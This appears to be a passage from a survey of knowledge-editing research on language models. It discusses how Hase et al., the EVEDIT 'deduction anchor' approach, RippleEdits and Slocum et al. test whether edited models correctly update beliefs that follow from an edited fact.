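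Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on sentences about an invented world so they could calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after each edit. In this world, a person's education makes some occupations more likely. When an edit to someone's education should have changed their most likely occupation, the model learned the new education every time but gave the new occupation only 1% of the time.

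That is a severe failure, but the expected answer depends on how they built the world. Their ideal reasoner infers a person's occupation only from education. A real biographer who corrected the name of someone's university would not revise the account of a well-documented career.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the best reply in *EVEDIT*. They say an edit should come with a "deduction anchor", the set of old beliefs that stay fixed. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, an empty anchor would leave out the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, so the model couldn't work out the tower's new country. An anchor containing every old belief that doesn't directly contradict the edit would include both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France", which can't both be true if the tower is in Tokyo.

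Listing the whole anchor would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues describe the event that caused the change. From "Engineers took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Tokyo", the model can infer that Tokyo is still in Japan and that the tower still has the same architect. In their tests, models' answers were more certain when the models were given the event than when they were given only the bare fact. For one of the five questions about each edit, the correct answer is "I don't know", whereas RippleEdits counted every "unknown" as a failure. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the events and the answers, so some of the answers may still be disputable.

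Slocum and colleagues do something similar by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the implanted fact is true. For example, if the fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, they can specify whether the Earth's year is still the same length.

The objection is weaker when correcting a written argument, because the other premises can determine what follows from the correction. The concert budget gives the price of hiring each chair, so correcting the number of chairs determines the total hire cost.
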